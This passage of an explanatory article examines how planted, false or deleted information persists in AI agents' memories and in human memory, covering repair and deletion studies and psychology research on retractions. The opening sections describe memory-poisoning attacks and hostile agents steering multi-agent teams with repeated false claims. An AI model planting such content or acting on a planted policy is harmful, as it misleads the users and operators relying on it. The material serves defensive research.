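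Removing the attacker's access would not remove the planted document, and investigators may not look for one. The researchers gave 64 cases of confirmed harm to a tool that works out what caused an agent's failure, and it identified the model as the cause every time. A sound model following a planted policy and a badly trained model with a clean memory can produce identical logs, and Ahad and colleagues prove that auditing only the model cannot distinguish these cases. A company that trusted the diagnosis would retrain the model and leave the document in the store, where the retrained model would retrieve it again.

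The proof doesn't apply to an audit that also examines the memory. A counterfactual test of the stored entries identified the responsible one 87.5 percent of the time, with no false alarms. Keeping provenance also helped. One existing defence labels untrusted text, but it lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 tests. Storing the label with the document blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

### Removing the claim as well as the agent

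Deleting a false claim from the conversation can work well if the operator finds all the copies. In a scheduling task described in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), hostile agents kept claiming that a participant would be travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which another agent had accepted this claim and asked the question again. The agents gave the false answer 58 percent of the time when they saw the full conversation, and 2 percent of the time after an automatic method removed the repeated claims.

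The method removed about 8 of the 17 messages in an average conversation. It classified 188 of the 220 cases as "redundant", which suggests that deleting one copy of the claim would often have left enough others, all derived from the same lie, to support the same answer.

The method was less selective in a task where hostile agents steered others towards worse assignments. After the removals, agents repeated their original choice 60 percent of the time when a better one existed, down from 82 percent. When no better one existed, the rate fell further, from 97 to 55 percent, so cleaning the conversation also made agents change choices that did not need correcting.

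Another approach is to redo the work that depended on the claim. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the contamination to its source, corrects it there, and reruns the affected agents in order. For agents working in a chain, this reduced the success rate of attacks through their prompts from 52.0 to 16.0 percent on common-sense questions, and of attacks through their memories from 29.3 to 6.7 percent.

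Zhou and colleagues replaced suspected attackers with copies of clean agents and corrected the replies of infected agents. In teams using GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of attacks through tools fell from 67.5 to 2.1 percent. A rival method that ejects suspected attackers left it at 50.3 percent. The two methods also detect attackers differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from correcting the infected agents.

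Both approaches depend on finding what the compromised subagent affected. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that recovery reaches only affected records that someone has found. It advises operators to quarantine suspect material and record what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to trace the rest.

The final output also needs checking. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes team discussions of news articles, where one malicious agent introduced false information into each discussion. The falsehoods appeared in 58.9 percent of the teams' final outputs, although the same model could identify all of them when it had the full article. Only 12.6 percent of the discussions contaminated early ended with a clean conclusion. The malicious agent stayed in the discussions, so the results don't show what a shutdown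 would have achieved.

Most of these experiments end with an answer, a vote or a short report. A finished program adds a difficulty because it runs independently of the agents that wrote it. In the purchasing office, the rule would still block the supplier after the operator had cleaned the transcript, rebuilt the summary and restarted every agent. A reviewer who checked the code against the plan would find no error, since the plan also leaves the supplier out. The office would have to regenerate both the plan and the code from clean information. Even then, orders already placed with other suppliers would stand. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also notes this limit on correcting information.

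## Does deleting a record clean an agent's memory?

Deleting a record cleans an agent's memory only if the agent has stored nothing else that came from it, and usually it has stored a great deal. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the usual cycle. When new messages arrive, the software searches the memory for related records and puts them into a language model's input, along with the new messages and a few recent ones. The model then writes new records, such as facts about the user or a summary of the session. Later searches bring those records back into the input, so the model writes new records partly from old ones.

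In one test, a small model read 2,795 turns of conversation and wrote 967 derived records. On average, 167 turns could have influenced each derived record, counting the turns behind earlier summaries. The researchers had planted 35 secrets in the conversations, such as a new door code, and the model copied 14 of them exactly into derived records. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, read a longer set of conversations and copied 60 of 71 secrets.

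Commercial chatbots have the same problem. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives one example each from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Copilot removed a fact from its list of saved memories but later mentioned it again, because the chat history still contained it. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed the city. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested requests to forget in 50 longer dialogues and found that the deleted information was still retrievable.

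### Asking for a secret after deletion

To measure how often this happens, Saleh and colleagues built two versions of an agent's memory for each of several hundred invented secrets. In the first, the agent received a message containing the secret, the software made a summary, and the user then deleted the message. The second was identical except that a neutral message replaced the one containing the secret. The second version is a never-exposed reference, so if the model reveals secrets more often with the first, the deleted message is the cause.

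After the deletion, the researchers asked directly for the secret once. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, gave it exactly in 68 percent of 200 cases, and in 64 percent of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secrets and wording. Versions that had not been exposed to the secret never produced it. Deletion worked in a simpler design where the agents' memory held only the original messages and no summary. Those agents never produced the secret either.

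The software in this test made each summary by joining the stored messages word for word, so every summary was certain to contain the secret, and the test measured only whether the model would repeat it. A summary written by a model may leave a secret out, as most did in Ameur and colleagues' first test. The model gave the secret in about two thirds of cases on average, but the rate was 72 to 100 percent when a message had stated the secret in full and zero when its parts came from separate messages.

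Splitting a secret across records doesn't reliably protect it, though. In another experiment, each secret combined a region, a code word and a number, which the memory kept as labelled parts in separate records. The rule for joining them was public. A search for the full secret would have found nothing, but three models (Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3) rebuilt it in 62 to 99 percent of cases. When the number was missing, no model produced the full secret, but the models still revealed the other two parts in at least 66 percent of cases.

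An operator running such a check also has to read the replies carefully. In one version, the researchers asked for answers in a format that their scoring program did not read. The program recorded no disclosures by Mistral or Phi-3, although the secret appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104.

Deleted information can also re-enter the memory through the model's own answers. After Qwen revealed a secret and the software let it store that answer, it revealed the secret again in every later session, compared with 84 percent of sessions without the new copy. The increase was similar for the unfamiliar secrets, but the other two models showed no consistent increase. A filter that blocked the exact secret prevented the new copy but did not affect the old summary.

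### Withdraw, rebuild and republish

A more thorough repair follows the provenance records from the bad item to everything derived from it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, set out such a procedure, which resembles the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s. They treat the memory as a network with an arrow from one record to another if the software used the first to produce the second. The repair has five steps:

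1. Follow the arrows from the bad record to find everything downstream.
2. Withdraw all of these records, so that the agent can't use them during the repair.
3. Work out how to rebuild each one from the remaining evidence. The software might rerun a calculation, for example, or ask a model to rewrite a summary. If too little evidence remains, the record stays withdrawn.
4. Choose which of the others are worth rebuilding.
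5. Rebuild those in order, starting with the ones that others need, and republish each one that passes its checks.

The choice of what to rebuild depends on each record's value and on the cost of rebuilding it. The method picks the set with the highest total of

value − λ × cost

where λ is the weight on cost. A set that includes a record must also include every withdrawn record needed to rebuild it. Suppose rebuilding a summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, a plan that needs the summary has a value of 3 and a cost of 2, and λ is 0.3:

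- Summary: 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2
- Plan: 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4
- Both: −0.2 + 2.4 = 2.2

The summary is worth rebuilding only together with the plan. If the plan had a value of only 0.7, the pair would total −0.1 and both would stay withdrawn. A large memory has too many possible sets to compare one by one. Zhao and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to finding a network's minimum cut, the split into two parts that severs the least total connection weight. Computers can solve this exactly and quickly.

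The researchers tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, a collection of tasks in which agents use software tools, and MemoryArena, which has long tasks spread over several sessions. They compared it with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep. After a source record became invalid, the existing systems left 69.8 to 94.3 percent of the affected items in use, while MemoRepair left none.

That zero follows from the design. The method withdraws everything downstream of the bad record, and the test assumed that the provenance was complete, so the method could not miss an affected item. Withdrawing everything and rebuilding nothing would also score zero. The experiments do show how much of the memory the method can restore. The table gives percentages of the items for which some repair was possible, so the shares of all affected items are lower. Cost is relative to attempting every repair.

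| Test and event | Restored by MemoRepair | Restored by attempting every repair | Cost of MemoRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4 | 24.6 | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1 | 48.8 | 0.57 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1 | 35.6 | 0.76 |

An agent can rebuild more of what it derived from a bad record if the record is corrected rather than deleted, because a correction supplies a replacement. For example, it can rebuild a stored answer to "What was this supplier's score in May?" from a corrected score, but not if the score was deleted. An operator who knows the right value should therefore supply it, unless the purpose of the deletion is privacy.

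Some agents also store learned skills as adapters, which need a separate repair. In a test with one such adapter, unlearning the withdrawn material only in the adapter left the agent using invalid information in 83.4 percent of its recorded actions. Repairing only the rest of the memory reduced that share to zero, but the adapter still reproduced most of the withdrawn material until the researchers combined the two repairs.

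### How complete does the provenance have to be?

Zhao and colleagues tested their assumption by removing provenance links at random. Losing 1 percent of the links left 17.7 percent of the affected items in use, and losing 5 percent left 61.8 percent. The effect is this large because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. Suppose the only route to a record is a chain of 19 links. If each link has a 99 percent chance of being present, the chance that the whole chain is intact is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83 percent, so the repair misses the record about 17 percent of the time. At 95 percent per link, it misses about 62 percent of the time. Real memories branch, but this simple case comes close to the measured rates.

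Complete provenance also requires deciding what counts as a source. A model may have 30 records in its input and use only two. Ameur and colleagues compared a strict rule, which counts everything in the input as a source of the new record, with a rule that estimates the sources by picking the three input items closest in meaning to that record.

Their system, LinEra, builds the links into the encryption. It calculates the key for each derived record from the keys of its parents:

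key = H(keys of all the parents, the record's own secret value)

Nobody can feasibly compute the function H without all of its inputs. Destroying an original message's key therefore makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups, without the operator having to find it all.

Under the strict rule, they prove that no record outside the message's descendants can depend on what the message said. The proof goes through the records in the order the model wrote them. If a record is not a descendant, neither the message nor any of its descendants was in the model's input when the model wrote that record, so nothing from the message could have reached it. The proof assumes the messages are independent of one another. It doesn't cover what the model's weights already contain, copies that have left the system, or other messages that repeat the same information.

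The table shows what happened to the 71 secrets in the larger test. An attacker had every file and all the keys that remained after the deletion.

| Method of deletion | Secrets at least partly exposed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Destroying the message's own key only | 67 |
| LinEra with guessed parents | 13 |
| LinEra with the strict rule | 0 |

With guessed parents, the attacker learned only the topic of the 13 secrets, such as the fact that somebody had a new door code.

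The strict rule has a high price. If users delete a random share p of all turns, a record with f turns behind it survives with probability of about

(1 − p)^f

Each of the larger model's records derived from 182 turns on average, and deleting 1 percent of the turns erased 73 percent of the records. When the model instead wrote facts from windows of four turns and did not read earlier memories, the average fell to 3.8 turns. The formula then predicts that deleting 1 percent of the turns will erase 3.8 percent of the records, which matches the measured loss.

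Losing 73 percent of the records also fails the never-exposed standard, because an agent that had never received those few turns would still have memories of the rest. Having the model rewrite the lost records from the surviving material largely solves this. The researchers asked questions whose evidence had survived and scored the answers by how much their wording overlapped with the right answer. For the model that summarised whole sessions, the score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the erasure and returned to 27.9 after the rewriting. With four-turn windows, it fell from 31.8 to 30.7 and returned to 31.8. Short inputs therefore improved the answers and reduced the harm from deletion, at least for models of this size.

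In a small trial, Mem0's own delete function removed every live memory that mentioned any of three secrets, but all three remained in its files because Mem0 keeps a history of deleted text. Adding LinEra removed the secrets, but also 10 of the 11 memories, because Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. More generally, *Always-On Agents* points out that a permanent log of where records came from helps an operator trace a problem but may also preserve what a user wanted to erase.

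Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, also uses the strict rule and limits the damage by giving the model only the five most relevant past messages. In a test with short personal facts, GPT-4.1 nano with DeLLM answered 2.5 percent of questions about deleted facts correctly, compared with 1 percent for the same model with no memory. An ordinary agent that had received the same requests to forget still answered 96 percent correctly. DeLLM kept all the facts it was supposed to keep. Deleting messages by similarity to the request, with a search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate, reduced accuracy on the other facts from 100 to 25.8 percent.

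DeLLM tracks links from messages to the model's replies, but not between a user's own messages. If someone deletes "I live in Paris", the message "I usually run next to river Seine" stays. The resulting memory probably matches that of an agent that never saw the deleted message, but it won't satisfy a user who wanted to keep the city secret, because the remaining message still hints at it.

### Summaries that lose their sources

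Even careful provenance records are often lost when an agent's memories are merged. According to *Always-On Agents*, provenance is usually the first thing lost, because a summary turns many records with known sources into one text with none. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a working product that, when merging records, rebuilt each one's details from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of sources supporting the record. The developers now test automatically that merging preserves this information. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, advises recording sources when the agent writes a memory, because someone who later reviews an unsourced record can examine only its text.

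Some researchers are trying to trace memories in finer detail. *LMLineage* (2026) links individual sentences in a summary to their likely sources, so an operator could delete one and keep the rest. In one example, it attributes a sentence 72 percent to the user's message and 28 percent to the model. This could avoid much of the unnecessary deletion that the strict rule causes, but such estimates can miss a source, as happened when LinEra guessed parents.

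A summary without its sources is also hard to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an order for 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, which comes to $46. The model wrongly accepts that the pens cost $27 in all, stores a total of $55, and discards the list of items. When a user later says that the figure for the pens was wrong, the model can no longer calculate the right total.

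In this situation, four of the eight models Kwon tested repeated the wrong total, though with an empty memory they would have said they didn't know. The other four declined to answer, but when a form required a number, they entered the wrong total 72 to 100 percent of the time. They never did so with an empty memory. Storing the items and prices instead of the total, in a note of the same length, largely solved the problem. Later corrections succeeded in 49 to 88 percent of cases when a weaker model wrote the notes, and the rate reached 100 percent with a stronger one. This method works only when the source is short enough to fit in the note.

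### Rebuilding a record correctly

Provenance can identify which records need rebuilding, but the new versions can still be wrong. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and rebuilding separately. The researchers created a year of messages, meetings and tasks for invented people. An assistant stored conclusions drawn from this data, such as a list of "important contacts", meaning anyone with a certain number of meetings in a recent period. The researchers then changed some of the definitions. A memory system that detected none of the changes had 7.5 percent of the affected conclusions right, while one that detected nearly all of them and had the model work out each conclusion again had 6.7 percent right.

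The four open-weight models tested, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, rebuilt at most 25 percent of such conclusions correctly, while exact calculation got at least 91 percent right. Having the model write a short program to run on the records closed most of the gap. A stronger Claude model did nearly as well as exact calculation when it could see every relevant record. A repair that relies on a model to rewrite conclusions therefore needs a capable model or, where possible, a program.

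Xu and colleagues also found that tracking only the records the model had cited detected every change of definition but missed records that became relevant later. This method would miss the purchasing office's unchecked delivery records in the same way.

*MEME* (2026) tested whether six memory systems would update a fact when another fact it depended on changed. For example, a user who moves to another city probably has a new commute. When the user had stated a rule that determined the new fact, the systems gave that fact 3 percent of the time. When there was no such rule, the right answer was that the old fact had become uncertain, and the systems gave that answer 2 percent of the time. When the user asked them to remove a fact, they stopped reporting it in 17 percent of cases.

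Most of the systems had stored both the rule and the change but failed to retrieve or use the change. The main tests used GPT-4.1 mini, which is far from the strongest model available. Pairing a simple file of notes with Claude Opus 4.7 closed part of the gap, at about 23 times the cost. Opus scored 91 percent overall when given the relevant facts directly, so the tasks were solvable and the main weakness was in the memory systems.

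An agent can also relearn information that was successfully deleted. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) treats an agent's weights, memory and tools as three routes by which information can persist or return. An agent with a clean memory might use its tools to look up the deleted information again. Blocking the tools would prevent this but would also remove abilities the user wants to keep.

### Contamination between users

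Records can do harm even when they are true and nobody has attacked the system. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use one memory for several users. In one example, a user asks an agent for the most frequent lab tests in a hospital database and adds that, for a particular report, microbiology cultures should count as lab tests. The agent stores its solution. When another user asks for the most frequent lab tests without that instruction, the agent reuses the stored solution and gives the wrong list.

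The researchers wrote 34 such instructions and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could do correctly without the instruction. They then tried to prevent the problem by having a model remove one-off preferences from each interaction before the software stored it. The table shows how often, in percent, the earlier user's instruction spoiled the later task.

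| Shared memory | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57 | 6 |
| eICU hospital records | 71 | 33 |
| MIMIC-III hospital records | 60 | 41 |

The researchers chose tasks that the instructions were likely to affect, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use, and the difference between the rows is more informative. The Slack agent's shared memory held only conversation, so removing the instruction from the text removed nearly all of its influence. The hospital agent also stored the code it had written. Cleaning changed the text but not the code, so the code still followed the first user's instruction. An instruction that changed a single step, such as rounding a number, left an identifiable line that someone could in principle remove. An instruction that shaped the whole method left no such line, and cleaning reduced the rate for these instructions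 on MIMIC-III only from 44 to 41 percent.

On eICU, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers that a user would have no obvious reason to question. A repair like MemoRepair would not start here, because nobody has withdrawn anything and the first user's instruction was right for that user's report. Provenance would help only if it also recorded where an instruction applies. Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each record with its user, task and scope, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code, but they tested neither idea.

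## Why do people keep relying on retracted information?

People often keep using a claim after it is retracted, even when they remember the retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. An operator can delete a record from an agent's memory, but a retraction leaves a person's memory of the original claim in place and adds a second memory. Similarly, a user who withdraws a statement only adds text to a language model's input. To escape the claim's influence, someone who heard the retraction has to recall that the claim was false whenever it becomes relevant.

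### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and later read that this was wrong and the closet had been empty. One of these groups read the correction immediately and the other read it near the end. The third group read from the start that the closet was empty, so it serves as a baseline that never saw the false detail.

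The students then wrote a summary and answered questions, such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay. The table gives the average number of responses of each kind per student.

| Response | Corrected at once | Corrected near the end | Never told about the materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that fit carelessly stored materials | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
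| Other reasonable explanations | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Direct mentions of the paint or gas | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Every student in the late-correction group remembered the correction, as did 91 percent of those who read it immediately. Excluding the few who had forgotten it did not change the pattern. Students in the never-exposed group occasionally mentioned paint or gas, though they had read about neither, so the false detail's influence is the difference between the groups, about 1.7 to 2.5 extra mentions per student.

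Readers may keep relying on the paint and gas because they drew conclusions from them before the correction, then failed to find and revise them all. These conclusions would be like the derived records in an agent's memory. Johnson and Seifert infer that people can also bring back a discredited detail and draw new conclusions from it. Students who read the correction at once relied on the false detail just as much as those who read it later, although they had little chance to draw conclusions beforehand. They learned about features of the fire such as the explosions only after the correction. The inference is indirect, because Johnson and Seifert did not measure what the students had concluded before the correction.

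### How large is the effect?

Johnson and Seifert named the effect in 1994, when they published five experiments of this kind. The first found a very large difference (d = 1.52) between readers who had seen the false detail and those who had not. Here d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

A close replication found a smaller effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, translated the story into French and tested 44 people online. For each of six questions, readers divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the paint and gas. Readers who had seen the false detail and its correction gave those answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 for readers who had never seen it. An even split would give them 15, so the readers who had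 never seen the detail hardly favoured them. The effect size was d = 0.69, but with so few people the plausible range is 0.08 to 1.29.

An earlier replication attempt was harder to interpret. According to Laurent and colleagues, the comparison group in two of Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments never read the original claim, but did read a correction saying that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the false cause as often as the group that had read the claim first. The correction may have removed the claim's influence on those who had read it, or its wording may have introduced the idea to the comparison group. Because the correction named the paint and gas, the comparison group could not serve as a true unexposed baseline.

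Corrections usually reduce people's reliance on false information. In the first web experiment in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018), readers who received a correction referred to the false cause significantly less than readers who did not. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) used invented reports of events such as an emergency landing. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliance on the original cause averaged 6.5 without a retraction and about 3.8 with one.

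Those two figures don't reveal how much influence was left, because nobody in the experiment was never exposed to the false cause. The calculation needs three groups:

share of influence left = (corrected − never exposed) ÷ (uncorrected − never exposed)

About 58 percent of the influence remained if never-exposed readers would have scored 0, but only about 23 percent if they would have scored 3. A score of 3 is quite possible, since people may agree that guidelines for flying in bad weather need review without believing that weather caused this landing. Sanderson and colleagues used 0 because they had no better baseline, and they recommend adding a never-exposed group in future.

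Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also suggest that corrections remove some, but not all, of the influence of false information. According to Laurent and colleagues, a 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy found that corrections moderately reduced belief in false information. They also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky as evidence that the influence remaining after a correction is generally small and varies with the circumstances. The very large effect in the original warehouse study is therefore a poor guide to how much influence remains after an average correction.

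### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments on what happens when people learn that all the evidence for a belief was invented. The participants, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then revealed that the scores were random and set in advance.

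Participants understood and accepted that their scores were false, but those given high scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than those given low ones. In Ross and colleagues' second experiment, observers who watched both the false feedback and its withdrawal also largely kept their first impressions of the participants. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, and Harman used findings like this to argue that people don't keep track of their reasons.

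One possible cause is that people explain the evidence to themselves and keep believing the explanation after the evidence is gone. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested this with two invented case files, one about a successful firefighter and one about an unsuccessful one. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. Some students wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers then told them that the files were fictitious, that chance had determined which version they read, and that nobody running the study knew the real relationship between risk preference and success.

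Finally, the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters in general would choose the risky option. The table gives the difference between the two estimates, in percentage points, from the second of two experiments. A positive number means the students expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

| Group | Files favoured risk | Files favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
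| Not told that the files were invented | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

About two thirds of the gap remained among the students who had written an explanation, and about half among the others. If the students had returned to the beliefs they would have held without the files, only chance differences would have remained. Each figure in the table comes from only ten students. The effect of writing an explanation was statistically reliable when Anderson and colleagues combined three measures of belief, but not on this measure alone.

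The students' explanations suggest how this happens. Students whose files favoured risk often described a successful firefighter braving danger to save people from a burning building, while an unsuccessful one stood by. Those whose files favoured caution described a successful firefighter who weighed the risks before acting. Either story can seem convincing without the files. In the first experiment, students who had written a general explanation like these kept their beliefs more than those who had only restated what was in the files. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it was too weak to be reliable.

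In Doyle's truth maintenance system, the student's explanation would count as a second reason for the belief. That reason remains after the files are withdrawn, even though the student thought of it only because of them. Anderson and colleagues concede that keeping the belief may sometimes be reasonable, because false evidence can draw attention to a real cause or a forgotten fact. Feldman similarly points out that a belief can gain a new justification after losing its first one.

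But chance decided which files each student read, and the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs. At least one group must have been wrong about the real relationship, however sensible each student's reasoning seemed. One student who had read the files favouring risk warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". By the never-exposed standard, the invented files still influenced both groups.

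These results also raise a practical problem for psychologists who deceive participants and tell them the truth afterwards. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note that most early research found that such standard debriefings generally did not fully correct the effects of the deception, which led researchers to develop fuller ones.

### Why a retraction may fail

Psychologists have two main explanations for the continued influence effect. The first, the integration account, is that readers build a mental model of an event, in which the paint and gas explain the explosions. Removing that cause leaves a gap in the model. Readers may fail to work the retraction into the model, or may prefer a complete but false explanation to a true but incomplete one. The second, the retrieval account, is that readers store both the false detail and the retraction, and the two compete when readers answer a question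 about the event. The false detail may come to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort.

Brain scans have supported both the account that people fail to integrate a retraction and the account that they fail to retrieve it. In 2017, Gordon and colleagues found that retractions produced different activity from other statements in brain regions involved in integrating information. This difference appeared while people read the statements, but not when they later drew on their memory of them. In a 2019 follow-up, the same group found no such difference during reading, and the results suggested that people failed to retrieve the retraction.

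Sanderson and colleagues tried to distinguish between the accounts by making integration harder. People seem to divide their experience into events, and moving to a new place can start a new one. Earlier studies found that people who walk through a doorway remember less about the objects in the room they left. Readers who move to another room between a false claim and its retraction should therefore find it harder to connect the two. If the integration account is right, they should then rely on the claim more.

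In the first experiment, students who stayed in one room scored 4.00 for reliance on the false cause, and those who changed rooms scored 3.57. In the second, students used virtual reality to play a detective at the scene of a burglary, where a betting slip and reports of gambling debts pointed to the homeowner's son. Emails later confirmed that he had been out of town. Students who read the emails at the crime scene scored 4.24, and those who moved to a police station before reading them scored 3.43. About a fifth of each group still chose to charge the son.

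There is weak evidence that moving reduced reliance, but strong evidence against the predicted increase. Sanderson and colleagues think this favours the retrieval account, since a change of place may have kept the false clue from interfering with memory of the retraction. But the design allows another explanation. All the students answered in a third room, so those who read the retraction at the crime scene moved twice before answering, while the others moved once. The first group's extra move might have weakened their memory of the retraction.

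In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read pairs of short news articles. In one pair, the first article said someone had deliberately started a bushfire. The second article either left this uncorrected, gave lightning as the cause, or gave lightning as the cause and reminded readers of the earlier report. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

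| Measure | No retraction | Retraction | Retraction with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that rely on the original cause | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recall of the original cause | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Recall of the new cause | – | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Recall that the explanation had changed | – | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Inattention does not seem to explain the failures. Readers spent more time on articles that contained a retraction, even allowing for length, and less on the details before and after it. The reminder made the original cause easier to recall but reduced reliance on it. This counts against the idea that people use a false detail simply because it is familiar. It fits the view that a reminder helps people connect the old information with the new.

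In the same study, Wong and colleagues also tested whether people with more working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over a short time, cope better with retractions, as they should if the problem is integration. They found no such advantage and count this as evidence against the integration account. However, the estimated reliability of their two working memory tests was only 0.31 and 0.35, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent scores, so the tests could easily have missed a real link. Better readers did respond more to retractions.

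Neither account is clearly better supported, and both could be true, because a retraction that a reader never connected with the original claim may also be harder to recall when it matters. Some people may also disbelieve the retraction, in which case it can be reasonable to keep believing the claim. But a retracted claim can still substantially influence readers who rate the retraction as highly credible.

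### When the effect reverses or disappears

A correction backfires if it strengthens the false belief or pushes people's attitudes past where they started. Early reports of this effect made people worry that corrections might do more harm than good. Later researchers often failed to reproduce it, even under conditions chosen to favour it, and most now regard it as rare.

*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2021) reports an apparent case of people relying on retracted information. In the first of two studies, 403 people rated an invented German hospital from −5 to 5, read an article about it, and rated it again. The article said the hospital had either the highest COVID-19 recovery rates in Western Europe or the highest death rates. Half of the readers then saw a correction. Of these, those who had read the bad news still rated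 the hospital 0.47 points lower than at first. Those who had read the good news rated it 0.53 points lower, which van Huijstee and colleagues interpret as a backfire effect.

The two groups' ratings fell by almost the same amount, although they had read opposite claims. Any connection with a false news story might have hurt the hospital's image, or people might have given lower ratings the second time regardless. The study can't rule out the second possibility because it had no group that rated the hospital twice without reading an article. Ratings of expected quality of care fell by 0.88 points after the corrected bad news and by 0.58 after the corrected good news, which is better evidence that the bad news still affected people after it was corrected. The corrections were also rather unconvincing, since they lowered belief in the articles only from 0.28 to −0.18 on a scale from −5 (certainly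 false) to 5 (certainly true).

Retractions sometimes work completely, particularly when the false claim concerns a person's character. In a study by Ecker and Rodricks, people read that a university student had slapped his girlfriend, then learned that he had not. The retracted claim had no lasting effect on their opinion of him. Other studies found lasting effects. Thorson reported that an allegation that a political candidate had taken money from a convicted felon still lowered opinions of the candidate after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the opposing party. A withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression also continued to affect how people judged a patient.

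One proposed explanation is coherence, or how well the false claim fits with what a person has read or already believes. The paint and gas explained the explosions, and a story about a corrupt politician fits what many voters expect of the other party. The slap explained nothing else that people had read about the student, so they could drop it without rethinking anything.

In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) used a series of partly connected statements about a man named John. In the first of three experiments, 301 people read 27 statements, most of them neutral. For some, the 13th said that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife. The 15th said that he and his own wife had met with a marriage therapist, which the affair would explain. The 19th retracted the claim about the affair. A comparison group read a harmless statement in place of that claim.

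An earlier study by the same group asked people for a new rating after each statement and found no continued influence. Repeated ratings may have drawn attention to the retraction, so this time people gave their opinion only at the end. The three experiments used different false claims. People fully discounted the retracted claim in two of them, but it still influenced opinions in the other.

A single related detail is therefore not enough to produce the effect reliably. Every group read that detail, so we also can't tell from these experiments whether coherence made the influence last in the one case where it did. The proposal is still plausible for events, where a retraction usually removes a cause, but it doesn't yet explain why some impressions of people survive a retraction and others don't.

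### Retracted trials in medical reviews

Institutions can also keep relying on retracted information, even when nobody has misremembered anything. A systematic review collects the trials of a medical treatment and often averages their results. If a journal later retracts one of the trials, the published average still includes its result until someone recalculates it.

Suppose three equally large trials of a drug find improvements of 1, 1 and 4 points, each with a standard error of 1. The average is 2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.1, so the reviewers conclude that the drug works. The journal then retracts the third trial because its data were invented. The remaining two trials average 1, with an interval from about −0.4 to 2.4, which is compatible with no benefit.

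A retraction is most likely to overturn a review's conclusion when that conclusion rests on few trials. If ten genuine trials had each found an improvement of 1, removing the false 4 would lower the average only from 1.27 to 1, and the interval would stay above zero.

Unlike many agents' memories, a review normally lists its sources, and recalculating its result without a retracted trial is simple. But somebody has to notice the retraction, find the reviews that used the trial, and then find the treatment guidelines that relied on those reviews. Recalculation also can't supply trials that researchers never ran because the false result seemed to settle the question.

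## What makes a correction last, in people and in machines?

Psychologists have tested several ways to make a retraction more effective. Some resemble the repairs to AI systems described in earlier sections, and one of them, inoculation, shares its name with a method for training language models.

### Filling the gap

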